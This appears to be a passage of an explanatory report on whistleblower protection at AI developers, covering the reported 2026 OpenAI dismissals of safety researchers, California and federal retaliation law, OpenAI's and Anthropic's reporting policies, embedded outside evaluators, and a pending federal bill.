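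Companies have good reasons to investigate some leaks. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. If the charge is true, he was trying to record confidential discussions of OpenAI's technology, and no whistleblower law would excuse him. Investigators who start with a leaked fact often can't tell at first whether the source was a spy, a gossip or a whistleblower.

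A company has less power to search a device that belongs to the employee. California generally forbids employers to demand access to personal accounts and messages, but it lets them ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. An employee can refuse but may reasonably fear that refusing will look like guilt.

### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

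Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and both studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. Wang, a programme manager, co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

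*The Wall Street Journal* broke the story. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that OpenAI had let in to examine the attack.

Disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side. People who handle sensitive information often use them as a routine precaution, and people who leak secrets use them too. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether there was a secret in them. But if OpenAI required staff to keep work conversations, turning on disappearing messages could have broken that rule regardless of what the researchers wrote.

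OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. It first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Bloomberg reported that at least some of that information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. After the three published an open letter on 8 October, OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'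 firing of safety team members* (2026).

The three researchers give more specific accounts of what OpenAI told them.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
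| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and top executives knew about his work with other companies. He removed sensitive details before he shared anything |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason in a meeting, not in writing. The company's head of safety told him it no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni's version of what he was told comes from Koch and his co-authors, who are critics of OpenAI.

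In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of an article in *The Information* about new model designs that are harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. They mention a rumour that someone had shared a memo written for the board, and say that OpenAI never raised this with them. They write that they had worked within the norms of the time, and that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone left at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed.

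Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. They disagree about whether the three broke any rule. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim because it hasn't publicly identified the information or the policy. They can't check the denial either, because the researchers can't publish the material to show that it was harmless. OpenAI could describe the rule without revealing any secret, and its refusal makes its account less convincing.

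Some of the researchers' supporters have gone further than the evidence. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote within days that it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. But Wang's reported offence had nothing to do with outside organisations. Korbak and Balesni say they were doing their jobs, which included talking to outside experts. They don't claim to have been exposing wrongdoing. If their account is true, OpenAI treated them unfairly, but it may not have retaliated against whistleblowers in the legal sense.

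Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a co-author of *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, writes in a comment quoted by Nolan that California law protects people who report to the government or inside their company. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to external safety organisations, and he thinks such disclosures probably shouldn't be protected. He wrote this before the researchers gave their side, and he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss them.

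The researchers might have a better legal argument if they had also reported a problem internally, for example by telling a manager that poor monitoring breached OpenAI's published safety policy. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their published safety policies, so section 1102.5 would probably protect such a report. None of the three has publicly described making one, and they would still have to show that the report contributed to their dismissal.

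Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions.

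OpenAI appears not to have published a reply by early December, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued. OpenAI may have replied privately, and it may have settled with one or more of them. Members of Congress can't compel an answer with a letter. When Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August about security lapses, both companies sent some information, but neither sent everything requested, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

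### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its "superalignment" team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. The stated reason was that they had leaked confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked.

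*OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz, 2024) summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave that June on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. He had also written a memo calling OpenAI's security far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for it. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for anything sensitive.

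OpenAI didn't respond at first. In July it told *The New York Times* that it appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but that they had not led to his dismissal. It also rejected his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called that "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report.

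Her case is even harder to judge from outside. The allegation has nothing to do with confidential information or AI, and a company has to take a discrimination complaint seriously. But if OpenAI wanted to remove someone who was obstructing a launch, such a complaint would give it a reason it could decline to discuss, citing the colleague's privacy. Her dismissal came after her opposition, but that doesn't show that one caused the other, because a safety executive probably opposes something most months.

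### What an employee has to prove

A worker who sues for retaliation normally has to show that she made a protected disclosure, that her employer took serious action against her, and that the disclosure helped cause that action. The employer can then argue that it had another reason. She must usually also show that whoever made the decision knew or suspected that she had reported. The better an anonymous reporter hides her identity, the harder it is to prove that the company acted against her for reporting.

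Courts disagreed for years about how much an employee in California had to prove, until the state's Supreme Court settled the question in 2022 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his manager had told him to tint slow-selling paint to the wrong shade so that the shop would mark it down and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. He complained twice to the company's anonymous ethics hotline and told his manager he wouldn't do it. PPG later put him on a performance plan for poor sales and then dismissed him.

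The trial judge had required Lawson to show that PPG's stated reason was a pretext, and ruled against him. The Supreme Court said this was the wrong test. Under California law, an employee has to show only that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for a legitimate, independent reason. Lawson could therefore win even if his sales were in fact poor.

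"Clear and convincing" means something like highly probable, though it has no official percentage. Suppose a jury is sure that a report contributed to a dismissal, but thinks there is a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. The company would win under the ordinary standard of proof, because 65% is more than half, but would probably lose under the California rule. SB 53 uses the same test for the employees it covers. Since 2024, California has also presumed retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report that section 1102.5 protects, although the employer can rebut the presumption.

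The United States Supreme Court read a federal statute in a similar way in *Murray v. UBS Securities* in 2024. Trevor Murray, who wrote research reports on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, told his manager that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant them. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because the jury hadn't had to find that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court held unanimously that Murray didn't have to prove such intent. A manager who removes a whistleblower because she has become awkward to work with can therefore break the law even if he bears her no ill will.

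Murray's claim fell under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders and some related offences. The Act has covered Anthropic's staff since November, but it wouldn't help an employee whose only concern is that a model is dangerous.

Even with this favourable test, Murray doesn't yet have a secure verdict. In February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed him, the appeal court again threw out the verdict in his favour because the trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him.

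### Applying the test to Aschenbrenner

Even if Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, a lawsuit under section 1102.5 would probably fail at the first step, because his memo described weak security, which broke no obvious law at an AI developer in 2023. His choice of recipient would qualify, since a board member counts as a person with authority inside the company.

A similar memo might qualify today. SB 53 requires large developers to follow a policy that covers the security of unreleased model weights, and the memo could report a breach of that policy.

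If the memo had been protected, the next two steps would be fairly easy. Dismissal is clearly a serious action, and he says OpenAI told him that the memo was one of its reasons. Employees rarely get such direct evidence. If he couldn't prove what he was told, he would have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the formal warning. The timing of his dismissal would be weaker evidence if it came several months after the memo.

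OpenAI would then have to show that it would have dismissed him over the shared document alone. The best evidence would be how it had treated other people. If researchers often sent similar documents to outsiders and received at most a warning, OpenAI's reason would look weak. But OpenAI dismissed Izmailov at the same time for alleged leaks. If he had never complained about security, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI punished suspected leakers whether or not they had complained.

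If Korbak could first show that he had made a protected disclosure, he would then need the same kind of evidence about his contact with METR. OpenAI has the relevant records, which cover its policies that summer, its messages to him about METR, and how it treated other staff who dealt with outside organisations. A court could order OpenAI to hand them over, but only if he sues and his case survives the company's first attempts to have it dismissed.

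### How an investigation can supply the reason

A company that searches an employee's records closely enough will probably find some violation. Suppose a careful employee has a 2% chance in any week of breaking a confidentiality rule in some minor way, perhaps by forwarding a document to the wrong person or discussing a project with a friend. Over two years, the chance that she has done so at least once is about 88%. If the company investigates only its critics, it will find real violations by most of them and can truthfully say that they broke the rules.

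So the company's reason for starting an investigation matters. Investigating everyone who opened a leaked file is much easier to defend than investigating only the person who complained, starting the week after the complaint, but employees seldom know which kind of investigation they were in.

An employee who reports a concern may also break company policy in the process, for example by copying documents as evidence, asking an outside expert for a second opinion or moving a conversation to Signal. The company can use the breach against her even if it discovers it only after dismissing her. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper dismissed a secretary, who sued for age discrimination. During the case, the newspaper learned that she had copied confidential financial papers before she left. The United States Supreme Court let her suit continue, but held that an employee in her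 position generally can't get her job back, and that her back pay should normally stop on the day the employer learned of the copying.

It can be hard for outsiders to distinguish an employee who did nothing wrong and lost her job for speaking from one who leaked a trade secret and now calls herself a whistleblower. Both cases involve a critic, an investigation and a broken rule. People tend to decide which one they are seeing based on what they already think of the company.

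### Penalties that leave no record

Employers can also punish people without dismissing them. At an AI developer, a researcher's work depends on computing power, unreleased models and restricted documents, and a manager can withhold any of these by doing nothing. Suppose a researcher used to get 500 chips for her experiments, but gets 50 after she complains. Experiments that took three days now take a month. She has few results at her next review, which gives the company a genuine reason to think poorly of her work.

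She would struggle to prove what happened. Chips are scarce, priorities change, and a company that fears leaks has a legitimate reason to limit access to its newest model. She may not know what her colleagues received, or that a meeting took place without her. California courts also require that an action materially affect the terms or conditions of employment, so minor slights are not enough. Courts can consider a series of smaller acts together, but only if she can show that each one occurred.

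After Lukasz Krupski complained about fire safety, Tesla moved him to a less visible position, which left some record. An employee who simply stops receiving interesting work has less evidence to show a court.

A damaged reputation may last longer than any of this. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and many of their safety researchers know one another. Suppose a researcher applies to six employers and would normally have a 20% chance with each. Her chance of at least one offer is about 74%. If a rumour that she leaks secrets halves her chance with each employer, the figure falls to 47%. Yet the number of rejections she should expect rises only from 4.8 to 5.4, so she couldn't tell from her rejections that anything was wrong. (The numbers are hypothetical and treat the six decisions as independent.)

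California law covers part of this. A former employer may not use a misrepresentation to stop a worker from getting a job, and section 1102.5 forbids a new employer to punish her for a protected report she made at an earlier job. But the former employer may tell the truth, and a statement such as "We dismissed her after an investigation into confidential information" could be accurate and still end her chances at another AI developer. Few people put such remarks in writing, and employers rarely explain why they rejected an applicant.

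Dismissal for an alleged leak doesn't always ruin a career. Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund that manages billions of dollars. But he already had a large audience and wealthy backers, which most researchers lack.

*How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an indirect threat that its writer attributes to the head of a leading AI developer. The leader allegedly said that other people, out of love for the company, might do unpredictable things that he couldn't control. When the writer looked for a lawyer, several large firms declined because a senior executive had apparently already consulted each of them, which gave them a conflict of interest. The writer names neither the company nor the firms and offers no documents, so readers can't check the account. Large developers also hire many law firms for ordinary work, which alone would create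 some conflicts.

An employee who fears this kind of treatment can keep a dated diary of what changed after she spoke, such as a project she lost or a meeting she no longer attends, and how her manager explained it. A diary made at the time is much more persuasive than a recollection two years later. She should keep it on her own device and leave out confidential details, because copying internal messages to support it may violate company rules and give the company a reason to punish her.

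## Whom can an employee of an AI developer tell?

An employee with good evidence of a danger can still lose her job because she told the wrong person. The table compares ten possible recipients for someone who works for an AI developer in California. "Violation" there means that she has reasonable cause to believe the company broke a law. If she reports a danger that involves no violation, she has to rely on SB 53, which covers only some safety staff, a few kinds of catastrophe and a short list of recipients.

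| Recipient | Legal protection in California | Technical competence | Power to act | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes, for a violation | Usually high | Can change the work or pass the report up | The manager may have made the decision she is questioning |
| Company hotline | Yes, for a violation | Depends on who reviews the report | Can start an inquiry, but rarely overrule executives | Colleagues may guess who reported |
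| Board committee | Yes, for a violation | Mixed | Can overrule the chief executive | Directors may rely on what executives tell them |
| Her own lawyer | The conversation is confidential | High on law, usually low on AI | None directly | Cost, or a lawyer without the right security clearance |
| Government agency | Yes, for a violation | Often low | Can demand records and sue | Slow, and may not understand the report |
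| Legislator | Clearest for a violation reported to an official inquiry | Usually low | Can hold hearings and attract attention | The report may become part of a political fight |
| Outside evaluator | Probably none | High | Can publish findings, within its contract | The company may treat the conversation as a leak |
| Safety organisation | Probably none | Often high | Can advise and campaign | Dismissal for a leak |
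| Journalist | Little or none | Varies | Can make the problem public | The company may trace her and sue |
| The public | Little or none | Very mixed | Can put pressure on the company | She cannot take a disclosure back |

California law doesn't cover reports to the people outside the company who know most about AI. An outside evaluator could probably tell within an hour whether a failed biology test matters, but the employee is much safer reporting it to a state official who has never seen such a test.

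An agency that can demand records can fill some of the gaps in its knowledge. Around the start of October 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models, Nolan reported. The Federal Trade Commission had just opened an investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. If an employee reports a violation to Bonta's office now, investigators there already have a reason to look for the matching documents.

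Protection is less clear for employees who go to legislators. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, protects employees who give information to a public body that is conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. That covers telling a committee that is holding a hearing, but it may not cover a private message to one member of Congress, even if that member has written the company an angry letter.

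Whistleblowers usually go to the press last. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article on AI whistleblowing has worked with many sources and found that almost all had tried an official channel first.

### Is it safer to start inside or outside the company?

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 began with a report inside the company, but that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally.

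The size of the difference in retaliation is very uncertain, because the 75% describes only successful cases. If 75% of all whistleblowers also started inside, these figures would mean that they suffered retaliation about six times as often as people who started outside, but if 95% did, the two groups would have suffered it equally often. No difference at all would be surprising, since a company can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

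The order in which an employee tells people can also affect her legal position. The US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager that the company misled investors, and loses her job before she contacts the SEC, has to rely on some other law.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious. That seems right, mainly because talking to a lawyer leaves all the other options open. The employee needs her own lawyer, not the company's. The National Whistleblower Center, which AIWI quotes, warns that company lawyers have to act in the company's interest and need not pass a complaint to the government.

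### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy as a three-page document in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. The new policy covers contractors and interns as well as employees and has separate procedures for misconduct and for "AI Safety Concerns".

OpenAI staff can report misconduct, which includes breaking a law or a company policy, to a manager, the compliance team, human resources, the legal department or security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The company aims to acknowledge each report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days (OpenAI, 2026). It checks for conflicts of interest, then assigns the report to a team. If the allegation is credible, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether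 anyone broke a rule.

An employee who raises a safety concern gets much less than one who reports misconduct. OpenAI prefers her to discuss the concern in the ordinary course of work, but she can take it to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance staff then consult experts and ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. They may also conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have already made. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". The new deadlines, which AIWI praises, appear only in the procedure for misconduct.

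Two employees emailed OpenAI's executives to warn that the company's tests were poorly monitored. The executives had this information and chose to keep testing. A reviewer who asked only whether the right people had made the decision with enough information could have closed the case without finding out whether the monitoring was adequate.

It can also be unclear which of the two procedures applies. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, as a safety concern, but counts an *intentional* violation of its safety policies as misconduct. Whether a skipped test is formally investigated may therefore depend on whether somebody skipped it on purpose, which is hard to know without investigating. An employee with grounds to suspect a breach of SB 53 may do better to report that, because any violation of law counts as misconduct.

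Compliance now runs OpenAI's hotline and coordinates the reviews. AIWI considers this an improvement on the 2024 arrangement, when the legal team had more control, but OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from the lawyers or the executives. Lawyers and security staff may still lead misconduct investigations, and the security team reportedly also searches for leakers. OpenAI has published no right of appeal to the board committee for someone who thinks Compliance got it wrong.

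OpenAI says it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify someone who reports anonymously, but she could still be traced in other ways. OpenAI can ask her questions through the system. Outside Europe, it does not explicitly promise to get her consent before sharing details that might identify her.

OpenAI's ban on retaliation defines it broadly, to include dismissing someone, isolating her or reducing her responsibilities. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and an employer would normally describe a punishment in those terms. AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce the ban, because American employment contracts usually preserve the company's right to dismiss people at will. An employee whose report falls outside the whistleblower statutes may have no protection except OpenAI's promise not to retaliate.

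OpenAI's policy is clearer about reporting to the government. Staff may report to any authority without telling the company first. The policy names the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline as examples, and mentions reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues". This addresses the most serious complaint about OpenAI's old agreements, which allegedly required staff to seek the company's permission before reporting. But the policy does not list evaluators, safety organisations or journalists, and it separately treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

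AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations. AIWI found no explicit commitment to several of SB 53's requirements for internal channels, such as monthly updates, though OpenAI may follow them in practice. OpenAI appears to go further than the law by letting all staff use the anonymous hotline for safety concerns.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic published its reporting policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of commitments on catastrophic risk. Anthropic said that other policies, which it had not published, dealt with other misconduct. In March 2026 it posted a revision that added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option is useful for someone who isn't sure and doesn't want to accuse anyone.

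Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises staff a choice of recipients for named or anonymous reports. One is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one other is an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Under the original policy, such reports went to Anthropic's president.

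The choice matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop or release models. Without it, an employee who thinks a release broke the RSP could have to complain to the person who approved it. The recipients Anthropic names are not lawyers, so she avoids the conflict of interest that worries critics of OpenAI, but she may face a different one.

Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly and document the findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, so an executive can't keep a report from the directors by dismissing it. Anthropic also commits to protect people who make reports from retaliation, though AIWI was still trying to determine the legal basis for that protection when it reviewed the first version.

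Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as voluntary and treats a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one that satisfies SB 53. A breach of the RSP alone may therefore break no law, in which case section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code would not protect an employee who reported it. Even if she used the reporting channel as Anthropic intended, she would depend on Anthropic's promise for protection. If the same conduct also breaches the compliance framework, she should say so in her report.

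If the tester worried about biological weapons worked at OpenAI, the company would accept her concern even if the launch followed every policy, but it might not investigate it formally. Anthropic would have to investigate only if she suspected a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Otherwise, she could use Anthropic's general forum for safety concerns or, if the concern was harmful use of its services, an emergency alert system. Anthropic describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

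Another of Anthropic's commitments may help employees notice problems. The company regularly publishes Risk Reports about its models and must share the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees, who can compare them with the public versions. A company that wanted to identify a critic among these employees would have at least 200 people to consider.

### The campaign for published policies

In July 2025 AIWI launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign with more than 35 signatories. It asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and, as a second level of openness, evidence of how well their systems work, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously and how often people suffer retaliation. In January 2026 AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published no whistleblowing policy.

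Karl Koch told Transformer that AIWI had offered to help the company that sent the cease-and-desist letter, before and after the campaign's launch. He said he would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. The letter makes it harder to believe that the company wants outsiders to examine its internal system, though it doesn't prove that the system is bad.

In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic both said they had unpublished whistleblowing policies. Anthropic published its policy a month later. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public policy at the Chinese developer Z.ai, which skipped the survey's whistleblowing section. Alibaba had a general code of ethics that sends reports to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation.

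The institute's January 2026 scores measure something narrower, whether a company has publicly promised that its contracts won't block safety reports. They ranged from 10 for Anthropic to 0 for Meta and xAI. AIWI reports that the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also got 0. An employee can use these scores to see what her company has promised in writing, but they don't measure whether her manager will keep the promise.

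Evidence on that would have to come from the second level, which no company had reached when AIWI reviewed the policies. Anthropic had given METR some figures informally. Raw counts of reports would be hard to interpret, because a company that received none might have no problems or might have a hotline that nobody trusts. The share of people who give their names when they report would be more informative, especially if it fell after a well-known dismissal.

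### Outside evaluators: permission without protection

AI developers used to give evaluators a few weeks to test a model. Some now let evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised an embedded team "ongoing, employee-like access" so that it could check safety practices and report incidents. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this work.

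Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with six METR researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

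This lets an employee show an expert the actual evidence, which she could not do through a service like AIWI's Third Opinion, and the expert can publish a conclusion without naming her. But there are six evaluators for about 5,300 employees, so she may have to wait. If she contacts them on company systems, Anthropic may well have a record of it.

She also has the company's permission to talk to them, though that isn't legal protection. The permission should defeat a claim that she broke her NDA by sharing what the company told her to share, but it doesn't bar the company from punishing her. Section 1102.5 probably doesn't cover a report to a METR researcher, even one with an Anthropic laptop, because the researcher is neither a government official nor an Anthropic employee. A lawyer might argue that a company that brings in outsiders to check its compliance has made them part of its own process,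 but the arrangement is too new for her to rely on that argument.

Permission can also be unclear or change. Tomek Korbak says that talking to METR was his job at OpenAI, and that OpenAI dismissed him over how he did it.

The evaluators have a similar problem, because the company can decline to renew their contract. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

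Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Social ties may make an evaluator reluctant to criticise friends, but they may also make it easier for an employee to approach an evaluator she already trusts.

METR could still be useful without the power to stop a release, so Gyges asks too much if that power is a requirement. An employee whose managers have ignored her would benefit a good deal if a competent outsider could publish that the managers were wrong. Anthropic's rules for the separate outside reviews of its Risk Reports explicitly let reviewers publish concerns about the company's conduct, provided they reveal no confidential information. AIWI also interpreted Anthropic's first noncompliance policy as letting evaluation organisations use the internal reporting channel.

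OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### What the White House Accord might change

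In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

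Auditors could help most at Meta and Google, neither of which had published a whistleblowing policy when AIWI last reviewed them. If the auditors are good and can talk to staff, an employee there will have someone nearby who understands her evidence and does not report to her boss.

But the pledge is voluntary. Koch and his co-authors note that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce them in court. The pledge also can't add auditors to the list of recipients in California's statute. An employee who talks to an auditor because her company has advertised its openness may be taking a bigger risk than she realises.

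An auditor's usefulness to employees will therefore depend heavily on the contract. An auditor who can interview staff only with a manager in the room will hear very little, but one who can speak to them alone, keep their names from the company and report any retaliation would be a real alternative to the hotline. The contract also needs to specify what the auditor must do after finding something serious. American securities law requires an auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company to take it to the board and, as a last resort, to the SEC. An auditor who finds a dangerous but lawful AI model has no such duty unless the contract imposes one.

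The coming standards could help by requiring companies to promise not to punish anyone for answering an auditor's questions truthfully. Companies would give up very little secrecy, since auditors have to keep confidential information to themselves anyway.

### Resigning and then speaking

Some people decide they can speak only after they leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports,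 2026).

An employee who resigns can no longer be dismissed, which removes most of her manager's power over her. She can give interviews without asking the press office, and she can criticise the whole direction of the company, which no hotline is set up to handle. Coxon's complaint was of this kind. A compliance officer could probably have done little with a report that two leading AI developers were both behaving irresponsibly.

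An employee who resigns is still bound by her NDA and by trade secret law, even if the company has promised not to stop her from criticising it. So people who resign tend to speak in general terms. Robinson knew more than almost anyone about how OpenAI wrote its safety reports, which is a good reason to take him seriously, but outsiders can't verify a description as general as "broken".

When an employee resigns, her greatest loss is access to the company's documents, internal models and decision-making meetings. Her knowledge soon goes out of date because the industry releases new models every few months, and the company can say it has since fixed the problem. Former colleagues may also become wary of talking to her. Resigning weakens her legal position too, because she usually can't sue over the loss of her job unless the employer had made conditions intolerable.

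Some employees can speak in general terms without leaving. *AISN #81* also reports that after Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. But he gave this as a personal estimate and judged current models to be low-risk. A less senior employee who said that the company's newest model was dangerous might get a different reception.

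Some people who speak out still find work in the industry. William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, signed the Right to Warn letter that June and testified to the US Senate in September. AIWI reports that he and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee who signed, now work at Anthropic, though a developer may be more willing to hire a rival's critics than its own.

An employee who already plans to resign can avoid some of these losses by making her specific report before she leaves. While employed, she can check her facts, use the internal channel, and report any violation to the Attorney General confidentially and with legal protection. After she leaves, she can talk publicly about the company's culture without having to reveal the evidence, because an agency already knows what evidence to request.

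## What would the pending American bills and the European rules change?

A bill before Congress would protect most people who work on AI in the United States when they report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. The European Union's AI Act makes many dangers a legal matter, and the EU already protects people who report breaches of it. Both the bill and the EU protections would make reporting safer for the tester who thinks a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. They would do much less to protect her shares, and neither offers a reward.

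### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has six sponsors, three from each party, led by the Republican Chuck Grassley. One of them, Chris Coons, argued that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers or the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for their work. Unlike California's SB 53, it sets no minimum for the company's revenue or computing power, and it doesn't require the person to work on safety. An engineer at an online lender who reports that the lender's AI model breaks federal discrimination law would have the same protection as a researcher at OpenAI. The bill would not protect a colleague who reports a privacy breach unrelated to AI.

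The whistleblower needs a reasonable belief that she is reporting one of these:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI

The last item would have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose memo about OpenAI's weak security described no obvious violation of law. But sending it to an outside director might still have left him unprotected. The bill protects internal reports to a supervisor, or to someone "working for the employer" who has authority to act, and OpenAI could have argued that the director didn't work for the company.

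Outside the company, she can go to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. California's general statute may not cover a private message to a single legislator, so this would be an improvement. The list leaves out journalists, outside evaluators and safety organisations.

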